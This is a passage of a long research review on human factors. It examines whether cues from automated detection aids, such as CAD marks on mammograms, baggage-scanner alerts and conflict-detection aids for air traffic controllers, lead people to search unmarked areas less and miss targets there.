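Suppose that f is 0.1, that a device is present one time in ten, and that the tank is worth 20 seconds of the person's time and the device 40, so that c is 1. While the tank is still missing, the next second of search is worth 0.1 × (20 + 4), or 2.4 seconds, which is more than c, so the person should keep searching. Once the person has found the tank, the next second is worth only 0.4, so the person should stop. The cue would reduce detection of the device even though the person behaved sensibly, the device was worth twice as much as the tank, and the cue carried no information about whether the device was there.

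"Matters a great deal" therefore has to mean that the target is worth searching for on its own. With these numbers, the device would have to be worth more than 100 seconds. If it were worth 1,000, a sensible person would search for it for about 23 seconds, whether or not a cue had already marked the tank, and would still miss about 9% of the devices that were there. Some misses would therefore be acceptable, but not a large difference in misses between displays with and without a cue, as long as the person was free to go on searching.

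This threshold is higher when time is more valuable. If each second matters ten times as much, because a soldier is exposed to fire or a driver has to watch the road, the device must be worth more than 1,000 seconds of ordinary search time before a separate search for it makes sense. A radiologist with a long list of scans who spends another minute on one scan gives up whatever that minute would have found on the next. Neglecting unmarked areas could therefore be reasonable under fire even if it would be careless at a desk.

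The instructions in the 1998 experiment gave the device top priority but didn't specify how long people should search for it. Taken literally, they imply that people searched too little with cues, and perhaps without them too. The evidence that cueing reduced attention inappropriately is therefore reasonably good for this task, but it depends on what the instructions meant, and the tank and soldier trials differed in more than the cue.

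An experimenter could remove the doubt about values by paying participants for each target and charging them for time. Fleetwood did something similar with Senders's dials in a 2005 dissertation that Eisma and colleagues describe. Participants earned different numbers of points for different dials and sometimes had to wait before a new dial appeared. Both changes affected how long they looked. Researchers could use similar payments in a cueing task to calculate when a person ought to stop searching, then check whether people with cues stop sooner than that.

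## Does complacency arise when automation finds information rather than recommends decisions?

If researchers ran that experiment and found that people with cues stop searching too soon, they would still have to decide whether to call it complacency. The term comes from a different kind of job, in which a machine does the work and a person watches for failures.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation that detects faults. Forty people used a flight simulation with a joystick, fuel tanks and automated engine gauges, of the kind that Bagheri and Jamieson later adapted. The automation detected some of the gauge faults, and the participants had to catch the rest. For some people, the automation's reliability (the share of faults it detected) stayed high or stayed low through all four 30-minute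 sessions, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the failures, and reliability made no difference.

The 33% figure covers everyone whose automation had constant reliability, including people for whom it was constantly poor, so it doesn't prove that good automation makes people careless. Varying the reliability helped, perhaps because someone whose automation gets worse every twenty minutes is regularly reminded to check it.

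The automation in this simulation also did much more than a cue does. It found a fault and fixed it, leaving the participant as a backup, whereas a person searching with cues still has to do the search. If neglect of uncued areas is the same phenomenon, it should at least change with the automation's reliability, come with fewer looks at the raw information, and get worse when other tasks compete for attention.

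### Does the neglect depend on reliability?

Complacency does arise with this kind of automation in the experiments that varied how reliable the cues were. Yeh and Wickens found that less reliable cues drew less attention away from an unexpected target. Moher and colleagues found that a misplaced red circle lowered the hit rate when circles were usually right but not when they were usually wrong.

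Those experiments varied how good the cues were, whereas the 1993 experiment showed that the steadiness of the automation had an effect. Other monitoring research partly addresses this difference. *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) cites a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo as evidence that people find it harder to detect failures when automation is highly reliable and the task is demanding.

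An experiment closer to the 1993 design would show red circles to two groups. The circles' accuracy would alternate between high and low across blocks for the first group and stay constant for the second, with the same average for both. If the neglect is classic complacency, the first group should find more of the Ts outside the circles.

### Do people look less at the raw information?

Complacency seems to arise in air traffic controllers when automation finds information for them. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. Pilots in the simulated airspace shared responsibility for their routes, which made conflicts harder to foresee. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. But when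 the aid was inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict less well than they did with no aid.

The comparison is fair because it involves the same conflict with and without automation. Parasuraman and Manzey add in their 2010 review that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. The aid was designed to find conflicts, not to tell controllers how to resolve them, so this is good evidence that people can neglect raw information even when automation only analyses it.

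Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, compared aids that missed conflicts with aids that raised false alarms. Controllers did worse when the automation was imperfect, even though they then felt more confident about working without it. Missed conflicts did marginally more harm than false alarms, which is what one would expect if people stop looking where they get no alert, but a marginal trend is weak evidence. The study is also not quite evidence about cueing, because a missed conflict is like a missing cue with no mark elsewhere to draw the controller's eyes.

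Visual search studies give mixed evidence on whether cues make people look less. Moher's participants stopped searching sooner when the circles were reliable. Drew's observers with simulated CAD covered almost as much of the display as observers without it, but fixated fewer of the unmarked Ts. Drew's result would not count as complacency if the term always meant spending less time on the raw image.

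But classic complacency can also occur when people are looking in the right place. In 1997 Duley and colleagues superimposed the engine gauges on the tracking task, where people were already looking. People still missed the automation's failures, so having the gauges in view didn't make people attend to them. This makes the two bodies of research look more alike, since people given cues also miss targets that they could have seen.

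### Why do people neglect uncued areas even with only one task?

In the 1993 experiment, complacency disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. People searching for a T also have only one task, yet cues still make them miss more of the unmarked Ts. This is the most obvious difference between complacency and the effect of cues, and it could mean they have different causes.

It could also mean that watching gauges leaves a lot of slack. In Bagheri and Jamieson's version of the simulation, a fault lasted ten seconds. If a person looks at the gauges at regular intervals of T seconds, and notices every fault that is there at the time, then

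share of faults caught = 10/T, up to a maximum of 1

A person with no other task might look every two seconds. If reliable automation led that person to look only every eight seconds, the share caught would still be 1. The person would be checking a quarter as often, and a researcher counting missed faults would see no effect. With a joystick and fuel tanks to manage as well, the looks are already further apart, so a further drop leads to misses. If faults lasted equally long in the 1993 experiment, catching 82% of them would correspond to a look every 12 seconds and catching 33% to a look every 30 seconds. (Duley's result is a warning against taking these intervals literally, because people can look at a gauge and fail to notice the fault.)

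When the targets were faint, people already missed many of the Ts without cues, so almost any loss of effort would make them miss more. When the letters in the CAD task were easy to find, people could put in somewhat less effort and still find them, and the marks didn't reliably increase misses.

On this explanation, single-task search fits the rule about competing tasks. Competing tasks matter because they use up spare capacity, and a hard search uses it up too. Because people have to spend time checking a marked object, it may also compete with the rest of the display, much as a joystick competes with a gauge.

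A second task may make people neglect the unmarked parts of a display even more when cues are present, but this remains a conjecture. In the 1998 experiment on searching for nuclear devices, participants had a second task both with and without cues, so the experiment can't show whether that task made the neglect worse. A direct test would give only half of the participants a second task and compare how much the cues increased misses in each half.

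### When highlighting fails

Horrey and Wickens (2001) studied a task between visual search and decision making. People judged a battlefield situation from a map and allocated resources to meet the threat. Automation highlighted the high-threat units, which directed attention to them without recommending a response. The highlighting improved allocation, but when it failed, half of the 16 participants missed the failure.

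This evidence bears more directly on the claim about uncued areas than the gauge experiments do, because the automation only guided attention and the map stayed in view. It also shows that neglecting those areas can affect a later decision, since people who overlook a threat will allocate their forces badly even if their reasoning is sound.

Eight out of sixteen is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The figure alone also doesn't show how many of the errors the highlighting caused. If four of the sixteen would have misjudged the same map without the highlighting, it accounts for only half of the errors.

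Warden and colleagues compared headset cues that supplied information but never recommended an action. The most effective cue misled people most often when it was wrong. So a designer can't predict how often a wrong cue will mislead people just from knowing that it supplies information.

### Do wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information?

There is good reason to expect more complacency when automation recommends decisions than when it only finds information. A person given only information still has to work out what to do and may discover an error while doing so, whereas a recommendation lets them skip that step.

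Some of the earliest evidence comes from Crocoll and Coury (1990), who gave people imperfect help with identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. One group received information about what an aircraft was, another recommendations, and a third both. All three groups benefited when the help was correct, but when it was wrong, people did worse with recommendations than with information alone.

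Sarter and Schroeder (2001) obtained a similar result with pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice can form on the wings or on the tail, and the two call for different responses. One aid told pilots where the ice was, and the other also told them how to respond. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that with either aid, pilots responded correctly more often when the aid was right but performed worse than with no aid when it was wrong. Pilots tended to follow wrong advice even when they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

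When McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared the two kinds of aid again, they didn't find that difference. This is a serious reason for caution, because the 2001 experiment is one of the most realistic demonstrations that the stage of automation matters. The failed replication doesn't undermine the finding that wrong information did harm, which came from comparing pilots with and without an aid.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested four aids for a military targeting task. One supplied information and the other three gave increasing amounts of help with the decision. Accuracy fell from 89% with correct advice to 70% with wrong advice. Wrong advice hurt performance most when the aid recommended a specific choice.

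Only part of the drop from 89% to 70% is harm from wrong advice. The rest is the loss of correct advice, which raises accuracy above what people would manage alone. If people working alone scored 80%, for example, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 10 points, and the lost benefit would account for the other 9. Rovira and colleagues included an unaided condition, and people given wrong advice were less accurate than those working alone.

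Leidheiser gave a version of the same task to 46 students and 44 people aged 65 to 75. They had to find the friendly unit and enemy unit that were closest together on a grid. The information aid was a table of the distances between all nine possible pairs, in the order of the enemy units. The decision aid listed only the three best pairs, closest first. Each aid was right on 80% of trials. While choosing a pair, participants also had to watch for a particular call sign, such as "Hunter-6", and click when it appeared.

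Leidheiser expected older adults to be more complacent, particularly with the information aid, because it required them to hold more in working memory. The two age groups didn't differ significantly, and working memory capacity didn't predict complacency. But both groups were more complacent with the decision aid, which required less of them.

The study measured complacency as high accuracy when the aid was right combined with low accuracy when it was wrong. Without an unaided condition, this measure can't distinguish a more helpful aid from a more harmful one. A shortlist with the best answer at the top would widen the gap between the two accuracies just by improving accuracy when it was right. The score also doesn't measure whether people looked at the grid.

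Another problem with using this experiment to predict the effects of cues is that the two aids differed in how much they left out. The information aid listed all nine pairs, while the decision aid omitted six. The decision aid was therefore the one that resembled a display with marked and unmarked parts, and the extra complacency might have come from the omission rather than the recommendation. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by listing all nine pairs with the best one at the top, which would recommend an answer without hiding any alternatives.

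### What happens when researchers can see people checking

Manzey and colleagues used a task that let them measure checking more directly. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had two other tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

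One group of students worked without help. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had an aid that also recommended what to do, and a fourth had an aid that carried out the whole plan once the student approved it. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and each click revealed one reading for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to check. The clicks therefore showed which students had accepted a diagnosis without checking it.

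The students became complacent with all three aids, and the stage of automation made no clear difference. But only the group with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to do the job by hand again. A system that leaves people to plan their own actions may keep them in practice without making them check its diagnoses.

The experiment shows that complacency doesn't require recommendations, but it can't show whether cues also cause it. Even the simplest of these aids stated a conclusion about what was wrong, whereas a cue only marks part of a display.

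An earlier experiment with a similar task suggested that more automation can lead to more checking. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator stopped it. People with the more automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses. But they had a fixed period in which to stop the system, so the two groups weren't under the same time pressure. Practice effects also made the results hard to interpret.

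### Combining the experiments

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises when the machine takes over more of a stage or adds later stages. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, starting from zero for unaided work, and correlated the ranks with people's performance. A correlation of 1 means that performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 means that it always got worse.

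The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed. Performance after a failure seemed most likely to suffer when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which supports the idea that information aids are safer.

The average for breakdowns comes from nine of the 18 experiments. With more automation, performance was worse in five of them, unchanged in two and better in two, though in one of those last two the correlation was close to zero. The results therefore varied a lot between experiments, which the average doesn't show.

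It also measures a different kind of failure, in which the automation stops and the person has to take over the job by hand. A system that leaves a landmine unmarked keeps running, so the person gets no signal to take over, and skill at working by hand is of little use without that signal.

More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, though they accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 experiments by reasonable criteria. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should derive design principles from observations of complex work instead of from laboratory results. Their objection matters more for a control room than for a screen with a few boxes. It also gives us reason not to assume that a rule about stages of automation will hold for a radiologist who also has a patient's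 history, earlier scans and a queue of other cases to consider.

### Are the costs smaller for cues?

The comparisons suggest that wrong information often does less harm than a wrong recommendation, although the pilot experiment didn't replicate and the life-support experiment found no difference in complacency. But nearly all these comparisons concern information that describes a situation, such as an aircraft's identity, the position of ice or the cause of a fault. The researchers mostly scored the final decision, which doesn't measure how well people search the parts of a scene that a system has left unmarked.

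Cues may also lack a safeguard that other information aids have, which is that people can check the aid against other evidence. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the wings can compare this with how the aircraft feels before acting, because that evidence reaches the pilot whether or not the aid is right. A cue, however, affects which evidence a person sees. A screener who never looks at a knife outside the red frame has no evidence that the cue missed it, however carefully he or she makes the decision.

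A wrong cue can greatly impair performance, as the experiment with red circles showed, so a designer shouldn't treat a cue as harmless because it leaves the decision to a person. The experiment doesn't show that cues are worse than recommendations, because the tasks are too different to compare in percentage points.

Comparing the stages within a single search task would be more informative. Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) made this comparison in visual search, using 24 participants and automation reliabilities of 90%, 70% and 50%. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability on Simulated Luggage*, made it in simulated baggage screening, comparing an "input aid" that helps the screener gather information with an "output aid" that supports the decision.

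Even within one task, the two kinds of aid are hard to make equivalent. Suppose half of all displays contain a target, and a system that answers only "target" or "no target" is right 50% of the time. It is no better than a coin flip. Now suppose a cue marks one object in a display of 20 that contains one target, and the marked object is the target 50% of the time. That object is ten times as likely to be the target as one chosen at random. People would be right to rely heavily on the cue and ignore the system's answer, although both are "50% reliable". An experiment that matches only the percentages could therefore find a difference in reliance that has nothing to do with the stage of automation.

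A fairer experiment would set the reliability of each aid so that both improve unaided performance by the same amount. It would then put some weapons outside the marked part of the bag and record whether people clicked on them. The aid that gives only a verdict marks nothing in the bag, so clicks on the same weapons would measure how much people search when they rely on a system that doesn't direct their eyes.

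### One phenomenon or two?

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Researchers had usually studied complacency in people monitoring a process and automation bias in people using a decision aid.

In their model, a person's tendency to rely on automation depends on their attitudes and traits, their workload, and features of the system such as its reliability and consistency. This tendency leads people to pay less attention to information that could contradict the automation. As long as the system works, nothing bad happens, and the good experience strengthens the tendency. A failure can weaken it. Manzey and colleagues later found that failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

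The experiments behind the model show why it emphasises attention. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier work with the life-support task in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them hadn't checked the readings that would have exposed the error, while a minority had checked everything and followed the diagnosis anyway. The errors therefore came mostly from failing to gather information rather than from bad judgement. People who had never seen the aid fail checked less than people who had.

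Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggested three ways people end up following a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. They may not check all the relevant readings, they may check them but decide to trust the aid, or they may open the right readings without taking them in. With a misplaced cue, a baggage screener might similarly never look at the knife, might notice it but trust the cue, or might look straight at it without recognising it. If the same failures occur in both tasks, it seems artificial to call them complacency in a control room but not at a baggage scanner.

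One reason to treat the effect of cues separately from complacency is that similar misses occur in searches with no automation. People who found an easy face in a forest stopped sooner and missed more of the hard ones, even though they had no system to trust. A cue that quickly leads someone to a real target could cause the same misses, even if the person had no opinion about the automation. Calling these misses complacency would attribute an ordinary feature of visual search to an attitude towards machines.

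Among search researchers, Yeh and colleagues wrote about cognitive tunnelling, and Moher and colleagues wrote about early quitting. Neither term implies that the person trusted a system too much.

The two positions disagree more about correct cues than misplaced ones. When a cue is misplaced, "complacency" is a reasonable name for searching less than the odds justify. When the cue is correct, as with the log beside the landmine, the term fits poorly unless people search less because of something they have learned about the system, such as that its cues usually lead to everything that matters.

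An experiment could separate complacency from the effect of having already found one target. In one condition, the first target would be faint but cued. In the other, it would be uncued but conspicuous enough for people to find it just as quickly. Both displays would also contain the same unmarked second target. If people missed the second target equally often in both conditions, finding the first would be enough to explain the neglect. If they missed it more often with the cue, and the difference grew as the cues became more reliable or as people had more tasks to do, there would be a good case for calling the difference complacency.

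## What happens to radiologists and baggage screeners?

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where CAD has been in use since the late 1990s. It suggests that clinicians miss more of the cancers that software leaves unmarked, but it is much harder to say whether this is because they search less. Unlike the students and online recruits in many of the experiments so far, who lost little by missing a letter T, clinicians who read mammograms (breast X-rays) have years of practice, a habitual way of searching and a strong reason not to miss a cancer. They might therefore search unmarked areas properly whatever the software does.

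### Twenty readers with CAD and nineteen without

A British trial found that computer-aided detection (CAD) made no significant difference to how well 50 clinicians read mammograms, but it included only about 16 cases in which CAD missed a cancer. To study what readers do in such cases, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 clinicians from the trial 60 new cases, half of them cancers, along with the software's marks. The software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine with no marks and marking only the wrong places on the other eleven.

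Readers chose to recall 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% when readers used CAD in the earlier trial. To find out whether the new cases were simply harder, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other clinicians read the same films without CAD.

| Cases | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
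| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

The cases were hard, but readers using CAD did worse on them than readers without it. Accuracy dropped from 46% to 21% when cues were missing and from 66% to 53% when they were misplaced. Both differences were statistically reliable, but the difference for correctly marked cancers wasn't.

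Both groups read the same films, but the readers were less well matched. Alberdi and colleagues recruited the group without CAD only after the group with it had done surprisingly badly, so they couldn't assign readers at random. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Adding a comparison group because of a surprisingly low score also tends to exaggerate the difference, since an extreme score is usually partly luck.

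The table gives some reason to think the groups did differ. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, even when CAD had marked the cancer correctly. A correct mark should make recall more likely, so the 9-point gap in that row probably comes from chance or from the CAD group being stricter about recalls. Subtracting 9 points from the other gaps as a rough allowance for this leaves a drop of 16 points when marks were missing and only 4 when they were misplaced.

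Signal detection theory similarly suggests that a stricter standard for recall could explain nearly all of the drop in cancers recalled with misplaced marks and a little over half of the drop with missing ones. On cases with no marks, the readers without CAD had a d-prime of about 1.07. Readers who were equally good at telling cancers from normal cases, but strict enough to recall only 6% of the normal ones, would have recalled about 32% of the cancers. The readers with CAD recalled 21%. For misplaced marks, the same calculation predicts 55%, and the readers with CAD recalled 53%. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very few cases.

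Only nine cancers were unmarked, and one of them accounted for 16 of the roughly 38 correct recalls with CAD. Six experienced readers later reviewed all 30 cancers, knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six cancers, four of them unmarked, probably couldn't be seen on the films. When those six are excluded, recall fell from 54% without CAD to 33% with it for unmarked cancers, and from 67% to 55% for cancers with misplaced marks. "Couldn't be seen" may be too strong, because the published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the four unmarked ones about a third of the time, compared with 12% for unmarked normal cases.

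### Did they search less, or decide differently?

The stricter standard may have come from CAD. The software put about two marks on an average case, so a case without any stood out as clean. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the earlier trial, in which the same people read every case with and without CAD, and found that readers had changed their minds on about 28% of decisions. Readers who were unsure about a normal case tended to move closer to clearing it when they had CAD. Alberdi and colleagues suspect readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, although the software was only meant to help them notice things.

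A reader can search the whole film, find a faint abnormality, and then dismiss it because the software hasn't marked it. This explanation is fairly plausible because the marks were on a separate paper printout and readers were told to look at the films in the normal way first. Those who followed the instructions had finished most of the search before seeing any marks. Readers who expected the software to catch what they missed might still have searched less carefully from the start, but nobody can tell because there was no eye tracking.

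The readers' reliance on the software was also reasonable, given what they knew. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked cancers, along with 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers about the change, and some didn't notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. By the standard of an ideal searcher, these readers had been misled about the odds of cancer in unmarked cases, rather than neglecting cases they knew to be risky.

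### The same readers with and without AI

Current AI systems mark mammograms more accurately than the CAD of 2004, but readers who use them still seem to miss more of what the systems leave unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of mismatched groups by testing the same ten readers twice. The readers came from the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without help, including 14 cancers that a commercial AI system had failed to detect, and read the same cases with that system six weeks later. The median reader recalled 71% of the 14 cancers (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

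However, everyone read the cases without AI first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have contributed. Readers also recalled fewer of the 14 normal cases that the AI had marked by mistake, and the median share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. If readers had simply followed the marks, they should have recalled more of these women. As in the 2004 comparison, readers became less willing to recall cases of both kinds.

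The scores attached to the marks might explain this. The system showed a mark wherever its suspicion score was at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal case with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall in that case without AI, but only two did with it. A low score of 10 beside a suspicious patch may reassure a reader in the same way as no mark. Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to recall patients in the second round. Giving half of the readers the AI in the first round would have distinguished between these explanations.

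Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of working with AI. If AI did cause the drop, clinicians can start to rely on a system without first seeing it perform reliably for months.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had failed to detect, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it. (Eyes normally make about four fixations a second, so these figures presumably count only some of them, such as long ones.) In comments quoted by Hall, the researchers attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by about 6%, while the share of cancers recalled fell by 45%. Similarly, people in the experiment with simulated CAD covered nearly as much of the display with CAD as without it, but missed many more unmarked Ts.

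The researchers wrote in their summary that readers' fixations were shorter on normal cases with false marks, by two hundredths of a second. In an opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane wrote that readers spent less time looking at the cases that contained cancer, which goes further than the data allow. A more useful analysis would show how often readers' eyes landed on the cancers they missed.

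### Where clinicians look when software marks the image

Other researchers have tracked clinicians' eyes in several kinds of imaging. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study in which three radiologists looked for lung nodules in 180 chest X-rays. The researchers set the boxes on the images to mark 80% of the nodules.

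Two other experiments used videos of the bowel, where clinicians look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Emma Helbren and colleagues showed 42 readers videos of CT colonography, a simulated flight through the bowel made from CT scans. Their study was published in *European Radiology*, and the trade site AuntMinnieEurope described the results in *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015). In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 21 people with varying experience 29 videos from colonoscopy, in which a camera passes through the bowel itself.

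| Study | Did people search unmarked areas less? | Did they miss more unmarked lesions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gommers and colleagues, mammograms | Yes. Their eyes covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it | Unknown, because the results combine marked and unmarked cancers |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Perhaps slightly, judging by the fixation rate | Yes, although everyone used the AI second |
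| Matsumoto and colleagues, chest X-rays | No. They covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, on images with a correct box | One radiologist did, and two didn't |
| Helbren and colleagues, CT colonography | Unclear, but marks held inexperienced readers' eyes for longer | Not tested, because each video had a single polyp |
| Troya and colleagues, colonoscopy | Probably. Their eyes travelled a shorter distance | Unknown, but they reacted to polyps no faster |

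The clearest evidence of narrower search comes from Gommers and colleagues. With AI, the radiologists in their study also looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds rather than 4.4, and became better at telling cancers from normal cases, so the researchers call the search more efficient. That is fair on average, but a radiologist who skips tissue can miss a cancer there that the AI hasn't marked.

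The chest X-ray pilot seems to contradict this, but its design was awkward. Every radiologist read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. They took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes, which gave them more time to cover the lungs. Some of that extra time may have come from being new to the images and equipment. The gaze analysis also left out every nodule without a correct box, so it can't show how people search when the software has missed something.

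In the same pilot, twelve nodules had no box and no false box elsewhere. One radiologist found eight of these without the boxes and two with them. The other two did slightly better with boxes, finding eight rather than seven, and seven rather than five. Average detection of these nodules fell only from 56% to 47%, because the small gains of two radiologists partly offset the large drop in the first. Another twelve nodules had a box in the wrong place. The first radiologist's overall scores imply eight of these found without boxes and none with them. The same person found 95 of the 96 correctly boxed nodules, and so followed the boxes almost completely.

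Helbren's readers looked at polyps sooner with CAD (after 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58) and identified 87% of them instead of 74%. Inexperienced readers' eyes followed the marks for longer, but they identified polyps sooner, although AuntMinnieEurope reported that CAD made readers spend longer on the scans. The extra time spent following marks could matter more in a video than in a still image, because a polyp can leave the screen while the reader is watching a mark. Helbren and colleagues suggested that readers might miss an unmarked polyp when a marked one is also on the screen, but they had no videos that could test this.

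Colonoscopy studies provide some evidence that a narrow gaze leads to missed polyps. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, describes one in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses. Those who looked more at the outer parts of the view tended to find polyps in more of their patients. Better endoscopists may just happen to look there, but in a randomised trial, guiding endoscopists' gaze towards the edges raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a precancerous polyp, from 39.2% to 53.3%, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*. If AI marks shorten the path of the eyes, as Troya and colleagues found, endoscopists who use them might plausibly miss some polyps at the edges. This is a guess, because nobody in that experiment had to find a polyp that the software had not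 marked.

### When cancers are rare

At least half of the women in these mammogram studies had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in real screening. People miss a larger share of targets of any kind when targets are rare, so reader studies might understate how much clinicians depend on marks. Testing this in a clinic is slow and raises ethical problems. One group of researchers took six months to slip 50 known cancers into the normal work of a screening service.

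In 2017, Kunar, Watson and colleagues studied the problem in the laboratory in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. Each experiment used 24 non-clinicians, with an average age between 21 and 25. After a short training session on recognising the targets, they searched real mammograms into which the researchers had pasted images of tumours.

In one experiment, everyone looked for the same tumour. A red box surrounded it 60% of the time, surrounded normal tissue elsewhere in the image 20% of the time, and didn't appear the other 20%. When half of the images had a tumour, people missed very few tumours in all three cases. When only 2% of the images had one, they missed 6% of the boxed tumours, 15% of those with a box elsewhere and 26% of those with no box. A separate group that never saw boxes missed 10%.

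Missing cues did more harm than misplaced ones, which may be because a tumour was less likely when there was no box. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box (about 0.5%) had a tumour, so people had good reason to move on quickly. When a box contained no tumour, the chance of one elsewhere in the image was still 1.7% (20 out of 1,190), close to the overall rate of 2%.

Overall, people with boxes missed about 11.5% of the rare tumours, slightly more than the group without boxes, so in this case the boxes didn't reduce misses. But the people with boxes searched 5,000 low-prevalence images over five sessions, while the others searched only 1,000. Boredom could have added to their misses, particularly on images with no box to prompt a second look.

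In a more realistic version, participants looked for any of four cancerous or four benign masses. With CAD, they missed 24% of rare cancers when the box was in the wrong place and 16% when there was no box, while a group without CAD missed 20%. People with CAD were also much more willing to report a mass, so their lower miss rate when there was no box doesn't show that the missing box was harmless. They reported a mass on 32% of the normal images without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% in the group without CAD. Calculated from the average rates, d-prime for cancers, which measures how well people told them apart from normal images, was about 2.0 without CAD, 1.4 when there was no box and 0.8 when the box was in the wrong place.

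Some of the apparent hits were probably reports of something other than the mass. Participants pressed a key for "present" without saying where the mass was, and then classified it as benign or cancerous. They classified 74% of the cancers correctly when there was no box, but only 60% when the box was away from the cancer. This drop would occur if some people mistook the tissue in the box for a mass and classified that instead.

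These results show that a missing mark can do more harm when targets are rare, at least among beginners looking for a single familiar target. We can't tell from them how large the effect is among radiologists, who see thousands of normal mammograms a year and know what they might be missing.

### A scanner that marks only explosives

Airport screeners have a similar job, with rare targets and little time for each bag. Their scanners can also be designed to mark only some threats. A scanner may mark suspected explosives but leave guns and knives to the screener, which makes every gun and knife an uncued target.

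Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contains an explosive, one in 100 contains a knife, and the two are unrelated. The scanner marks 90% of explosives and nothing else. In a bag with no mark, the chance of an explosive drops to about one in 10,000, while the chance of a knife is still one in 100. A sensible screener would look less hard for explosives and just as hard for knives. It would be a mistake to treat the bag as generally safe because it has no mark. Most of the medical cases are less clear-cut, because a missing mark does make a cancer less likely.

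Selective marking might even help. Kunar and colleagues cite research in which people who looked for two kinds of target at once were slower and less accurate than people who looked for one. One proposed reason is that they give up on one kind in favour of the other. A screener who can leave explosives to the machine might search better for knives, but would no longer find knives by chance while looking for explosives.

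The closest experiments, Warden's with landmines and Nicoll's with a rare threat in a video game, gave mixed results, and neither used professional screeners. Chavaillaz and colleagues simulated a baggage scanner that raised an alert for every weapon, so their study can't show what happens when a system doesn't flag a whole class of threat.

Airports could settle this more easily than hospitals because many already project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and test them. Operators could insert the same knife image into bags with an explosives mark, bags without one, and bags at checkpoints where the explosives software is switched off. Comparing detection rates for marked and unmarked bags would measure how much a mark draws attention away from the knife. Comparing unmarked bags with the software on and off would test whether screeners treat the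 absence of a mark as an all-clear.

### Does expertise protect people?

Experience gave the readers in Helbren's study some protection, since CAD marks held inexperienced readers' attention for longer. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, suggested that experienced readers may be more aware that CAD misses polyps, and so more concerned to scan the whole surface of the bowel.

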